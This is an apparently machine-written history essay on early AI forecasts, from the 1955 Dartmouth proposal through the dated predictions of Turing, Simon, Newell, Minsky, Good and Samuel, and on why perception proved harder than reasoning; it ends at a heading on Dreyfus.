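# Early predictions about artificial intelligence, and why some tasks proved easier or harder than expected

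## What the first AI researchers set out to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do. It began as a field in the United States in the mid-1950s, when digital computers had just become large enough to run programs that proved theorems or played checkers. Several of its founders soon forecast that machines would match human thought within years or decades, but the dates they gave passed without this happening. Progress also came in an unexpected order. Researchers needed only a few years to program some tasks that seemed to demand high intelligence, such as proving theorems in logic, while seeing, walking and ordinary conversation remained difficult for decades. The claim that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa, is usually called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist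 Hans Moravec.

### The Dartmouth proposal

The field of artificial intelligence got its name from a proposal in August 1955, in which four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM and shared responsibility for the design of its 701 computer. Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had developed the statistical theory of information.

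In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned for ten people to work for two months on a budget of $13,500. They based the project on the conjecture that people could, at least in principle, describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. They then set out seven problems.

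1. **Automatic computers.** A computer can simulate any machine that does a job. The computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small for the higher functions of the brain, but the four men thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.
2. **Language.** Much of human thought may consist of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture. Nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out examples.
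3. **Neuron nets.** How should one arrange simulated neurons so that they form concepts?
4. **The size of a calculation.** If a machine can check whether an answer is right, it can try every possible answer in turn. That is inefficient, and to do better one needs a theory of how much computation a problem requires.
5. **Self-improvement.** A truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and the four thought some existing schemes for this deserved study.
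6. **Abstractions.** How might a machine form abstractions from sensory and other data?
7. **Randomness and creativity.** Creative thinking may differ from competent, unimaginative thinking by a dose of randomness, with intuition to guide it.

Seeing and moving are not on this list, apart from the word "sensory" in the sixth item, but they do appear in the separate research plans that the four attached. Minsky wanted a machine that would pair abstractions of what it sensed with abstractions of what it did, and so build an internal model of its surroundings where it could try out actions before taking them. Shannon remarked that people discussing mechanized intelligence usually picture a machine proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. He preferred to start with model brains in very simple environments and work up to those activities gradually. McCarthy planned an artificial language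 that, like English, could express conjectures and refer to its own user. Rochester wanted a program that showed originality. He thought this could be achieved either by copying the brain or by working on a class of real problems, and he admitted that he did not know "how many years or generations it would take".

The proposal was more modest than its reputation. The only result it tied to a date was "a significant advance" towards at least one of four aims, given the right people and one summer. The aims were machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, class the proposal as a plan, meaning a prediction that whoever carries out certain steps will reach a certain goal. They find no excessive optimism in the full text, but conclude that its predictions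 were badly wrong because every task in it proved much harder than the four had supposed. The wording supports the first judgement better than the second. On Armstrong and his co-authors' reading, the four went wrong by assuming, without writing it down, that human intuition about which tasks are difficult could be trusted. In 1955 they had no particular reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence was much harder than the mathematics computers could already do.

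The summer fell short of even the modest version. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that the foundation gave $7,500, that the money came late, and that most invitees who came stayed for short periods that did not always overlap. "There was no real joint work," he wrote. Only two groups had results from running programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had a checkers program that learned. McCarthy wrote from memory, and he remembered asking for $15,000, which is $1,500 more than the typescript has. The error is small, but it is a reason to prefer documents to recollections of past predictions. In 2006 McCarthy added that the main trouble was the participants' separate research agendas. He had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI, but none came. Human-level AI means,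 roughly, a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, though authors define it differently.

After the summer, the organizers circulated a list of interested people, in which they defined their problem as making a machine "behave in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". This is a practical definition. But people call someone intelligent for playing good chess, not for crossing a room without falling over the furniture, so a researcher who follows the definition has little reason to begin with the second task.

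### Symbols, search and neural networks

Most early programs were symbolic AI, meaning they reasoned by manipulating explicit symbols and rules written by people. For example, a symbolic program might store "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" as formulas and derive "Socrates is mortal" by a rule of logic. This idea was less obvious in 1955 than it looks now. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that the rest of the computer field regarded computers as machines for handling numbers and measured a computation by how many multiplications it needed. AI researchers were proud that their programs contained no multiplications.

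These programs mostly used their symbols to search for solutions. Minsky's survey of the young field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), dealt mostly with well-defined problems, those with a systematic way to decide whether a proposed solution is acceptable. He pointed out that every such problem is trivial in one sense, because a machine that goes through all the possibilities will eventually find a solution if one exists.

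The difficulty is that the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps, which is called the combinatorial explosion. If a problem offers *b* choices at each step and takes *d* steps to solve, there are *b*^*d* sequences to try. In chess, one move by each side can be played in about 1,000 ways, so a game of 40 such pairs of moves has 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible courses. Minsky used this figure for chess and gave 10^40 for checkers. Faster hardware alone could not solve the problem. Minsky added that even if all the particles in the galaxy formed one parallel computer running at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, the chess calculation would still take impossibly long.

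He and his colleagues favored heuristic search, which explores possible steps towards a goal and uses rules of thumb to choose which to try first. A chess program that examines captures before other moves is using a heuristic. Such a rule may sometimes fail, but it is worth having if it improves performance overall. Newell wrote that by about 1965 it had become clear that the main AI programs all worked this way. The programmer states the problem as a space of possible situations, and the program then uses heuristics to pick the next step, evaluate the resulting situation and compare it with the goal.

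A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from examples. The best-known early one was the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, it was a room-size grid of 400 light sensors that learned to sort images. Rosenblatt (1958) introduced it in his laboratory's bulletin as a machine that would recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control".

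Minsky had doubts about hill-climbing, a method in which a machine changes each parameter slightly, sees whether the result improves, moves in the direction of improvement and repeats. He granted that it had one great advantage, since the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of parameters and so avoids the combinatorial explosion. But he argued that on really difficult problems a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one, which leaves the machine with nothing to guide it. Relatives of hill-climbing now train the largest neural networks, so Minsky, a leading expert, underrated a method that later became very important.

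A toy problem is a small, fully specified task that researchers use to test a method before trying harder cases. In one popular example, a program must work out that a monkey can reach some bananas by pushing a box under them and climbing on it. A closed domain, such as chess, has complete, fixed rules. Looking after a child for an afternoon is an open domain, because it has no such rules and nobody can list beforehand everything that might matter. Although its rules fit on a page, chess is not a toy problem, because the search is astronomically large. Minsky's well-defined problems were nearly all closed, and by his own account most of the experimental work he reviewed came from theorem proving and from games with precise rules.

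### The machines they had

The IBM 704 was one of the leading scientific computers of the late 1950s. The Computer History Museum, in *IBM 704 Electronic Data Processing System*, gives its price as $2 million, its weight as more than 30,000 pounds, and its number of customers as 123. IBM (1955) listed memories of 4,096, 8,192 or 32,768 words of 36 bits each in the machine's manual. The largest held about 147 kilobytes, and a phone with 8 gigabytes of working memory holds more than 50,000 times as much.

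The gap in speed is wider. The 704 could do up to 12,000 additions of decimal-point numbers a second. The graphics processor in a good current phone does on the order of a trillion arithmetic operations a second, roughly 80 million times as many, and a single data-center chip for AI work does around 10^15, though at lower precision. The Dartmouth proposal said that programs were a bigger obstacle than machine capacity. That was a reasonable view for theorem proving, but it is much less clear whether it was reasonable for vision, and the answer matters a good deal to any explanation of why vision took so long.

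### How the field split

A 1955 list of research problems included both neuron nets and language, but ten years later people in different professions were working on them. Newell's 1983 essay is the fullest account of this separation by someone who took part in it. He warned readers that he was partisan and that his dates were approximate.

By his account, everyone who wanted to mechanize mental functions still attended the same conferences in the early 1960s. They disagreed on several questions, and by about 1965 researchers who agreed on one usually agreed on the others.

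| | Artificial intelligence | Pattern recognition and cybernetics |
|---|---|---|
| Describes intelligence by | programs that manipulate symbols | continuous quantities, as in physics |
| Typical tasks | games, theorems, puzzles | recognizing letters, speech and images |
| Looks for ideas to | psychology | the physiology of the brain |
| Aims at | performing a difficult task | learning |
| Form of the system | one step after another | many units working in parallel |

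(Cybernetics was the study of feedback and control in machines and living things.) AI research also settled in the new computer science departments, and pattern recognition in electrical engineering. In 1971 the organizers of the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition. Newell noted that this only confirmed a separation that already existed.

The split mattered because the people who kept the name "artificial intelligence" worked on problem solving, and to them the tasks of the other camp "seemed relatively trivial". Minsky's survey shows an early sign of this attitude. He made pattern recognition one of the field's five main areas, along with search, learning, planning and induction, but he treated it chiefly as a way for a problem-solving program to identify the type of problem and choose a method. Newell also traced to this period what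 he called a myth about which human abilities are easy to automate.

AI researchers returned to vision in 1965, beginning with Lawrence Roberts's program for recognizing solid blocks with flat faces, and three laboratories in Massachusetts and California soon started large robotics projects. But the field's early reputation rested on games and proofs, which also make up most of the successes its own literature records from its first decade. Part of the contrast between easy reasoning and hard perception could therefore be a selection effect, a false pattern that comes from which cases people noticed or recorded.

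### Two kinds of forecast

A timeline forecast predicts when human-level AI will exist. A milestone forecast predicts when a machine will do one specified task, such as beating the world chess champion. Claude Shannon came close to making a milestone forecast in a 1950 paper on computer chess, which named some developments possible "in the immediate future". AI Impacts, a research group that collects old predictions, reproduces his list, which includes machines that translate between languages, carry out logical deduction, route telephone calls and orchestrate a melody. If items like these have dates, a reader can check them one at a time, provided that everyone agrees on what counts as translating. A timeline forecast is harder to check because its author may have had a private idea of what "human-level" means. The Dartmouth proposal contains neither kind of forecast, and the founders made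 their dated forecasts later.

Several kinds of evidence indicate how accurate those forecasts were and why some tasks were solved before others. The founders' original texts show what they predicted and by when, but not how many colleagues agreed. Critics' writings show which difficulties people could see at the time. Histories of individual tasks, such as chess or speech recognition, show what delayed progress on each, and theories about skills that people find effortless have to fit those histories. Researchers can also test Moravec's paradox by measuring the difficulty of tasks that weren't chosen for being surprising. Surveys and scored collections of forecasts come closest to giving an error rate, but only for predictions recorded clearly enough to score later.

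## The founders' forecasts, read in their original sources

Between 1950 and 1970, the founders published their forecasts with target dates, most of which were 2000 or earlier. Later writers have often shortened these forecasts or copied them from one another. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, read the original texts to find out how much the failures of that period should reduce confidence in new forecasts. He concluded that the optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it because of some famous quotations.

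The British mathematician Alan Turing made the first of these forecasts in 1950. Simon and Newell published four predictions in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and Simon and Minsky each made broader ones in the 1960s. I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, gave four estimates, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964) and *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, published a list of forecasts for 1984 and graded them in a 1983 talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*.

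| Author | Year | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | After five minutes of typed questions, an average interrogator will have at most a 70 percent chance of telling machine from person | about 2000 | About 25 years late |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer "will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | About 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed |
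| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Missed, though nobody had agreed on a test |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about such programs | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines will be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed, and still untrue in 2026 |
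| Minsky | 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky died in 2016 | Had not happened by then |
| Minsky | 1967 | Within a generation, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | about 1997, if a generation is 30 years | Missed |
| Good | 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
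| Good | 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosive development in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good | 1964 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | end of 2000 | Missed |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |
| Samuel | 1964 | Computers will learn from experience and converse freely | 1984 | Missed |

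Turing's forecast was narrower than people usually describe it. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted how often interrogators would be right after five minutes, but he set no pass mark. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes the forecast in one place as a 30 percent pass rate, which is close, and in another as a prediction that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2000, which is a bigger claim than he made. No machine met even the narrow version by that year. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that in five-minute conversations, interrogators took the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a human persona, for the human 73 percent of the time. Turing had also thought that a memory of about 10^9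 binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would be enough, but models of this kind need far more.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Simon delivered the four predictions on November 14, 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, in an address he had written with Newell. They began by complaining that operations research, which applies mathematics to managers' decisions, worked for well-structured problems, while most of what executives decide is ill-structured.

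The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts that include their definitions. They call a problem well-structured if it can be stated explicitly in numbers and solved by a known and practicable method. A problem can fall short in three ways.

- Its main variables may be symbols or words, as when an executive drafts a policy on sick leave.
- Its goal may be vague. How good is a school system?
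- Nobody may have a practicable method of calculation, which they thought was true of most practical problems.

Simon and Newell claimed that heuristic programs had begun to solve ill-structured problems, and listed the evidence. Their own Logic Theorist found proofs. Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another program designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, from the customer's specifications to the finished design. Another played fair checkers, several played rudimentary chess, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the manner of Palestrina. Simon warned his audience that such programs were "still very few".

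These were remarkable results for 1957, but apart from the music, every task on the list has an exact goal, such as a valid proof or a motor that meets its specification. The programs were evidence that computers could solve problems that had no practicable method of calculation. They were hardly evidence about problems with vague goals, and none of them did anything like drafting a sick-leave policy. The address moved from the first kind of problem to the second in a few sentences and ended with the claim that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon and Newell put no date on this claim, but Muehlhauser thinks they probably meant the next few decades, given the ten-year predictions beside it.

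Some of the predictions are easier to check than others. The first is clear because there is only one world chess champion. The third, about music, depends on which critics one asks, and a judge had already told Simon that the ILLIAC's music was aesthetically interesting. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov, Sullivan (1997) reviewed all four predictions in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to a mailing list. He counted the chess prediction as arguably fulfilled. For the theorem prediction, he could offer only a 1996 computer proof of a conjecture that a mathematician had posed in the 1930s, so the program proved the result without discovering it. He knew of nothing that fulfilled the music prediction and found the psychology prediction hard to judge.

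Conversable Economist quotes the psychology prediction without its final phrase, which makes the prediction look much weaker than it was. In that version, most theories will take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". Most theories in psychology were already qualitative statements, so the prediction reads as a truism. Sullivan's fuller version ends "about the characteristics of computer programs". With that phrase, the prediction was a bold one, and it proved wrong.

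The mathematician Richard Bellman protested at once in a letter to the journal that had printed the address. Simon and Newell (1958) replied in *Letter to the Editor*. They summarized his view, that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist," and then answered each charge.

### Quotations that mislead

Simon's 1960 sentence about "any work that a man can do" may be the most quoted forecast of the period. In the original, it comes in the middle of a passage about the work that people would keep. Simon relied on the economic principle of comparative advantage, which holds that each party should do the tasks at which it is relatively best, even if the other party could do all of them better. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to operate and leave the typing to him. Simon therefore expected people to keep jobs that require flexible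 handling of rough surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment, as well as some problem solving and some face-to-face services.

Muehlhauser takes the passage as a reason to doubt that Simon had human-level AI in mind. This seems too generous. Comparative advantage limits which jobs are economical to give to machines, but not what machines can do. Simon began the famous sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically", so he did claim that by 1980 machines would be capable of any work. The full passage does change the picture of his judgment about difficulty, because he already ranked manual work on rough ground among the tasks where machines would have the least advantage, which is roughly the order that Moravec later made famous.

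Minsky may never have made a second well-known prediction attributed to him. In a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a mobile robot built at the Stanford Research Institute, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. The AI historians Daniel Crevier and Pamela McCorduck report that Minsky denied the quotation in writing when he saw it. In an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up".

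There are other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described Shakey hurrying from office to office, but Bertram Raphael, who worked on the project, told McCorduck that the team had been changing computers at the time and had never given Darrach a demonstration. Darrach also claimed that the robot could have explored the Moon for months without instructions, though according to Crevier it could barely get along a straight corridor.

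Minsky may still have said something of the kind. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the written denial, and people have an obvious motive to disown a forecast that failed. But according to the historians, Minsky disowned this one before it had failed. It was also about twenty years more optimistic than the forecast he published under his own name in 1967, which is the better one to cite.

Moderate quotations also need to be checked against their sources. In the 1997 interview, Minsky said that he had held a realistic view around 1970, and he summed it up with McCarthy's remark that, with hard work, an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years. The earliest such remark Muehlhauser could trace is from 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take "five to 500 years".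 Minsky's version with "four" dates from 1981. By 1977 the first optimistic dates had already passed, so the remark is poor evidence of what either man expected in the 1960s. The little evidence of McCarthy's earlier view suggests that he was more optimistic. Moravec, who later worked in McCarthy's laboratory, wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had started its AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, though this is also a recollection, and second-hand.

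In 1960, J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, argued for a close partnership between people and computers. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

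### How Good moved his date

Good is unusual among the early forecasters because he gave ranges, reasons and revisions. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, *if* it came within the next 100 years. He thought this condition "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that he gave a 60 percent chance to success within the century and, given success, an 80 percent chance to his range of dates. The chance of such a brain arriving between 1972 and 1989 would then be 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. Unless "odds on" meant near-certainty, the forecast was much weaker than "AI by 1979".

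Good saw the enormous number of neurons in the human cortex as a reason to doubt success, but he also listed reasons to expect it. He expected that within ten years electronic units might be a million times as fast as neurons, as well as more reliable, small and cheap. He also argued that evolution had been blind and wasteful, whereas engineers could select intelligently, and that general-purpose computers had already simulated some intelligent behavior. Finally, he said people could analyze conscious thought by introspection, although he admitted that this didn't work well for unconscious thought.

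Good remarked in his lecture that a person can recognize a face without being able to draw it, and he said the difficulty of designing automata lay in "expressing in conscious terms what is unconscious". If that is right, introspection helps with logic and chess but hardly at all with recognition. Good had anticipated one of the main later explanations of why vision was hard, yet he set his central estimate at 20 years.

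In 1962, Good argued that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine as intelligent as a small lizard, an animal that cannot play checkers. A machine as intelligent as a baby could then be built for many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. He guessed that the whole sequence, including an explosion of progress once machines designed their successors, would take until 1978 and cost $10^8.7 (about half a billion dollars), give or take a factor of ten. Like Moravec later, Good thought the hard part was reproducing the skills that people share with animals, but this insight gave him no way to estimate how long that would take.

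In 1964 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought that one would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1962 he had estimated that the machine would arrive in 1978, but by 1970 his estimate was about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

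The comparison isn't exact, because a really useful brain need not be ultraintelligent. But Good's two targets were fairly close together. In 1959 he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the point of explosion, and in 1964 he guessed a machine of ordinary human ability could become ultraintelligent at double the cost. So at least part of the shift was a change of mind about the difficulty.

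Good predicted what the machine would be like much more accurately than when it would be built. He expected a very large artificial neural network with units working in parallel, able to handle ordinary language and taught partly by rewarding its successes. This is a fair outline of the leading AI systems of 2026. He also suggested connecting the artificial neurons by miniature radio transmitters, which proved unnecessary.

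### Samuel's audit of his own forecasts

Samuel's first forecast about checkers concerned his own project. In the late 1940s he and his colleagues at the University of Illinois planned to build a computer in a few months, while he wrote a checkers program for it. The next spring, they would have the machine play the winner of a championship match in a neighboring town, and they expected the publicity to bring in money for a better computer. Recalling the plan in 1983, Samuel asked, "How naive can one be?" Nearly two years after they made it, he had a program, but the computer was still a design on paper.

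He was more careful in *The Banishment of Paper Work*, a 1964 article about the world of 1984. He assumed that computers would be 100 to 1,000 times as fast, about a hundredth of the volume, and far cheaper. In the 1983 talk he judged these assumptions roughly right and was satisfied with most of his inferences from them. Very large computers did exist alongside small personal ones, which people also used as terminals to reach central stores of data. Computers did the world's accounting, and the automatic control of industrial processes was well advanced.

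Samuel was assessing his own predictions, and a stricter judge might rate them lower. He admitted that large public databases were arriving later than he had predicted. He had also written that advanced countries would keep only a few libraries of printed books, as museums, but by 1983 he found printed books "very comforting" and was less sure.

He wrote that he had "completely missed the mark" on AI. He had expected two basic problems to be solved by 1984. The first was learning, or getting computers to improve with experience, and the second was instruction, since in 1964 nobody could simply converse with a computer. He still thought these were the right two problems, but they were nearly as far from being solved as before. He quoted the *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*'s statement that "in general, learning is not noticeable in AI systems." Its third volume did have 388 pages on learning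 and inference, but he was embarrassed that much of that space went to work about twenty years old, most of it his own.

Samuel blamed neglect for the failure. Graduate students did much of the research and chose thesis topics they could finish quickly. Sponsors also wanted quick results, and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had given a speech recognition program five years when he thought it needed ten. Companies preferred to build expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and they hired away the people best able to do research. Other researchers moved into applications on their own initiative, and fads drew people away from problems that later became bottlenecks.

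These reasons explain why people didn't work on learning, but not why learning is hard. Samuel expected this objection and conceded that critics would blame his "gross failure" to realize how difficult the problems were, but he did not answer them. In a 1962 article he had written that the limitation was "not in the machine but in man", and he seems to have kept to that view.

As of 2026, his forecast about conversation has come true. Anyone can give a language model instructions in plain English, correct it and ask it to try again. This became common after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, about 38 years after the date he gave. His forecast about learning has come true only in part. Modern systems get nearly all their abilities by learning from examples, so nobody could now call learning unnoticeable. But developers usually fix a model's connection strengths before they release it.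 The model can use what is in the current conversation, or notes saved from earlier ones, but it doesn't normally improve through practice as Samuel's checkers program did.

His advice was better than his forecast. In 1983 he told the field that communication between people and machines would make no real progress "until it is treated as a learning problem", because children learn to talk without anyone setting out to teach them. Researchers did eventually solve the problem with machine learning, but they used more text and computing power than any laboratory had in 1983, so more effort alone would probably not have been enough.

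He ended with five forecasts for 2004, all about computers, explaining that he would start with them because his record there was better. They included a pocket computer that would double as a telephone and hold about sixteen thousand bytes, and the chance to watch any film ever made at home for a fee. He was right about the direction but predicted far too little memory, so his failures in AI can't come from a general habit of expecting too much of technology.

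### The grounds for optimism

The founders based their predicted dates mainly on rapid early results. Minsky told a panel in 1961 that the IBM 704 was solving problems about ten times as difficult as it had two or three years before. The machine was the same, so the improvement must have come from better programs. He bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. He doubted that, with a larger memory, it could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible.

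That rate of improvement measured progress on problems researchers had chosen because they could state them exactly, though anyone who saw it might have extrapolated it. A program that proves harder theorems each year may be getting no closer to reading a newspaper, and nobody could measure how far apart the two abilities were.

The second basis for the forecasts, faster hardware, was sounder. Samuel's assumptions about speed and size held up well. Good's forecast was less accurate. In 1964 he wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, but the Cray-1, the best-known supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million. Even the correct hardware forecasts were little help in predicting AI, because no one knew how much computing a given skill required. The computers of 1984 were much as Samuel had assumed, but they still couldn't converse.

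Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, and McCorduck wrote in 1983 that the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s explicitly believed that if they understood great chess playing, they would have reached the core of human intellectual behavior and could then apply the same principles elsewhere. The two writers added that somebody might have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and how many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

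This account dates from long after the events, and not everyone at the time believed that chess was close to the whole problem of AI. In 1964, Good justified chess programs on the modest ground that they taught something about AI without being too difficult to write. He added that much of what looks like imagination to an amateur is routine for a master. For those who did hold the belief, short forecasts were reasonable, because programs already played chess, though badly, and most of what remained was improvement.

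Some early researchers also expected psychology to explain how people think. In a 1994 history, the journalist Harvey Newquist reported that the first researchers saw their ignorance of this as a minor problem, and that most expected to solve it within a few years.

### Was the Dartmouth estimate reasonable?

Armstrong and colleagues argue that in 1955 the Dartmouth proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, though it turned out to be wildly wrong. Its four authors had first-hand experience of computing. They had repeatedly built simple models of complicated problems and refined them until they were useful, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Armstrong and his co-authors call this an implicit use of the outside view, or forecasting a case from the record of similar past cases. Logic and information theory had also made great progress, and computers already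 did mathematical work that had once required highly skilled people.

They raise two doubts of their own. The early successes might have been the easiest, with much slower progress to follow. The IBM 701 also had only 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected AI from such machines had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. They judge this assumption neither obviously wrong nor obviously right.

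A figure already known in 1955 further weakens the organizers' ranking of programs above machine capacity as the obstacle. In 1959 Good put the number of neurons in the human cortex at about five billion, citing an estimate that dated from 1899 and had hardly changed. That is about 68,000 neurons for every bit of the 701's memory. Neurons and bits are different things, and the organizers did allow that existing computers might be too small, but with a gap that large they had little basis for their ranking.

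The organizers' record of success is also weaker evidence than Armstrong and colleagues suggest. It consisted of problems that someone had managed to state exactly, because those are the ones that mathematicians and engineers finish. Nobody had yet stated the problems of language and vision exactly. An outside view depends on choosing similar cases, and the organizers' past successes were a biased sample.

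A reader of *AI prediction case study 1* objected to that choice on other grounds. The proposal had a scope, a staff, a budget and a schedule, so the reader compared it with ambitious research projects such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer program, which failed. People who plan such projects often start from the deadline and the budget and fit the goals to them. On this view, someone could have predicted disappointment in 1955 without knowing how difficult language was. The objection is a good one against the summer's schedule, but it is weaker against what the proposal actually promised, a significant advance on at least one problem, because that promise was vague enough to be hard to break.

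The organizers were probably right to try, but had too little evidence to expect quick success. Later forecasts are harder to excuse. When Minsky wrote in 1967 that a generation would be enough, researchers had more than ten years of experience with programs that worked mainly in closed domains, and a government advisory committee had reported the year before that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation.

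### What remembered quotations leave out

Historians and journalists repeat these forecasts mainly because they are striking, and a bold forecast that failed is more striking than a cautious one. Samuel's mostly correct predictions about personal computers and databases are much less famous than Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do. An error rate calculated from the famous quotations would therefore overstate how often the founders were wrong.

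Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no statement about how fast the field would move towards human-level AI, and he suspects that optimists had more reason than doubters to write about it. The thirteen forecasts in the table come from only six people, whose views were not independent. Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war, Simon and Newell wrote together, and Minsky supported his own optimism in 1961 by saying he believed Simon and his colleagues shared it.

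The wording also makes some forecasts hard to score. Only Turing and Good attached anything like a number to their uncertainty. Minsky's "I am convinced" of 1967 suggests a high probability, but his "may" of 1961 is compatible with almost any probability, so no one can score it as simply right or wrong.

We also can't tell from the quotations how many colleagues agreed. At the 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky argued for optimism but failed to persuade John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, and Shannon also had doubts. The first known survey of researchers dates from 1972, after the ten years in Simon and Newell's forecast had passed.

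## What critics predicted at the time

Critics also made forecasts, which should be judged in the same way as the founders' forecasts, by what exactly they predicted and whether it happened. A critic who wrote that digital computers would never translate well risked being proved wrong by later events, unlike one who only asked when the promised machines would arrive.

### Pierce and Shannon in 1961

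In 1961 John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, spoke in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lecture series on the future of computers. He began by saying that he was no expert on computers, then described some limits of existing programs. Muehlhauser reprints long passages from the discussion that followed. McCarthy replied that Pierce was right about current applications, but that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static, relying on the computers of the day and partly on practices that were already obsolete.

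Pierce said that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what a properly programmed IBM 704 might eventually do, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" His complaint was fair, because nobody can lose a bet that has no deadline. But Pierce added that he did not know what was going to happen, so he made no forecast that could be checked later. He went on to chair the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to stop funding machine translation.

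Shannon accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, if the brain is a machine. But he cautioned that the imitation might run far more slowly than the brain, and that somebody would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do. He also thought that computers and brains worked very differently. A brain keeps working despite many faulty parts, while one wrong connection usually makes a computer fail. The computers of 1961 did one small operation at a time, while a large share of the brain's neurons are active at once.

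Shannon concluded that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer. Groups of components would do each job together, and no single component would have a simple, describable function. The machine would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

Shannon was about half right. Large neural networks do spread each function over many connections, and engineers can rarely say what a single connection is for. But these networks run on digital chips, which do many operations in parallel, as he thought the brain did. Most of the change he hoped for came in software.

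In a 1963 article, Shannon expected no spectacular results from simulated neurons "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He thought that first-rate translation would require some primitive notion of meaning, and that this might take a while. He also thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. These predictions held for at least twenty years. Neural networks eventually succeeded because of better training methods, more data and faster hardware, rather than the breakthrough in neurophysiology that Shannon had thought they would need.

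### Dreyfus's signs of stagnation

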